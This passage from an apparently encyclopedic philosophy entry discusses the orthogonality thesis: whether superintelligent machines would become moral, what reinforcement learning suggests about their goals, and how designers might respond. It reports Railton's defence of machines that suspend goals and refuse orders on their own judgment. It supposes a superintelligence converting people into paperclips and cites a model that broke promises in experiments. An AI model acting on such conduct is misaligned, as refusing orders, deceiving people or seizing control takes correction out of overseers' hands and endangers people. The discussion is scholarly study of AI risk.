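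Dung then argues that even the strong version would give us no protection. Consider an amoralist professor who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to do anything. Perhaps by "I ought to" she means only that other people would say she ought to. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict how anyone will behave. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned us all into paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it hadn't really made a moral judgement.

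A defender of the argument could reply that a machine that can't make moral judgements doesn't know the moral truths, and so isn't superintelligent. But this would only change what we call the machine, which would still be able to out-plan us and would still want paperclips. Strong internalism makes the second premise harder to defend, because it implies that a machine without the right motivation can't have moral knowledge, however well it reasons.

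### What training suggests

Dung adds an argument from reinforcement learning. Engineers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward they specify, however pointless, as long as rewards aren't too rare. If the reward function determines the system's final goal, then that goal is independent of the system's ability to achieve goals, much as Bostrom claims.

It is doubtful that a machine's goals can be inferred from the rewards used to train it, since *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) and experiments by Højmark and colleagues (2026) showed that training can produce tendencies that designers didn't set out to reward. But neither result suggests that systems tend to become more moral as they become more capable. Højmark's model broke promises, which is evidence of the opposite, but only weak evidence, because the model was far from superintelligent and had no safety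 training.

Dung leaves open whether every reward could produce the very wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need. If some could not, general intelligence would place some limits on goals. But if real training resembles the toy model in *Physics of RL*, varied training would favour the goal of a high score rather than the good of other people. Dung also allows that his argument may not apply to systems trained by other methods.

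### What designers should do

Armstrong treats the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals, so they must work on the goals directly. *Superintelligence 9* recommends proceeding "as if" the thesis is true, since internalism and moral realism are both open to doubt and the risks are serious. This seems sensible, because careful work on a machine's goals would probably do little harm even if the machine would have become moral anyway.

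Railton agrees that designers need to take care over ethics, but he doesn't think they should build in a fixed set of principles. Nobody knows which principles to include, and children don't learn ethics that way. By the age of three or four, they question rules they think are unfair or harmful. Railton would like machines to learn by working with people, starting with curiosity and a readiness to trust, which bad experiences can reduce. He also wants machines to be able to suspend a goal when they find evidence that it is causing harm. A machine with this ability could refuse a good order as well as a bad one, but Railton thinks a powerful machine without it would be more dangerous.

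Müller and Cannon instead think the main danger comes from machines with great instrumental skill that people design or use badly. On this view, controlling machines looks like a quite different problem from restraining a superintelligence.

Häggström describes a possibility between these positions, which he credits to Armstrong. Reflection might lead machines towards one of several final goals, depending on where they started. Designers would then have to find out which starting points lead to good goals.

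If objectivism is true, a machine may have a strong reason to spare us and still ignore it. Designers would have to make the machine care about its reasons as well as recognise them. Even then, they couldn't be sure that it would spare us, because the moral truth might not favour us. Bostrom has considered that pleasure might be the only good, in which case a perfectly moral machine might replace us with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. Häggström reports that Bostrom suggested a compromise: the machine would convert almost all of the accessible universe into such matter and leave us the Milky Way.

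If a desire-based theory is true, a machine with alien goals may have no reason to spare us, and we couldn't accuse it of overlooking one. But most of us want ourselves and other people to go on living, so we have a strong reason to build a machine that cares about people instead. On a desire-based theory, its designers would thereby give it a reason to spare us. An objectivist would say that they had made it responsive to a reason it would have had anyway.

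Objectivists and desire-based theorists would respond differently to a machine that reaches a moral conclusion its designers dislike. An objectivist has to take seriously the possibility that the machine has noticed a reason the designers missed. A desire-based theorist will ask whether acting on the conclusion would serve anything people want and, if it wouldn't, will say that people have no reason to act on it.
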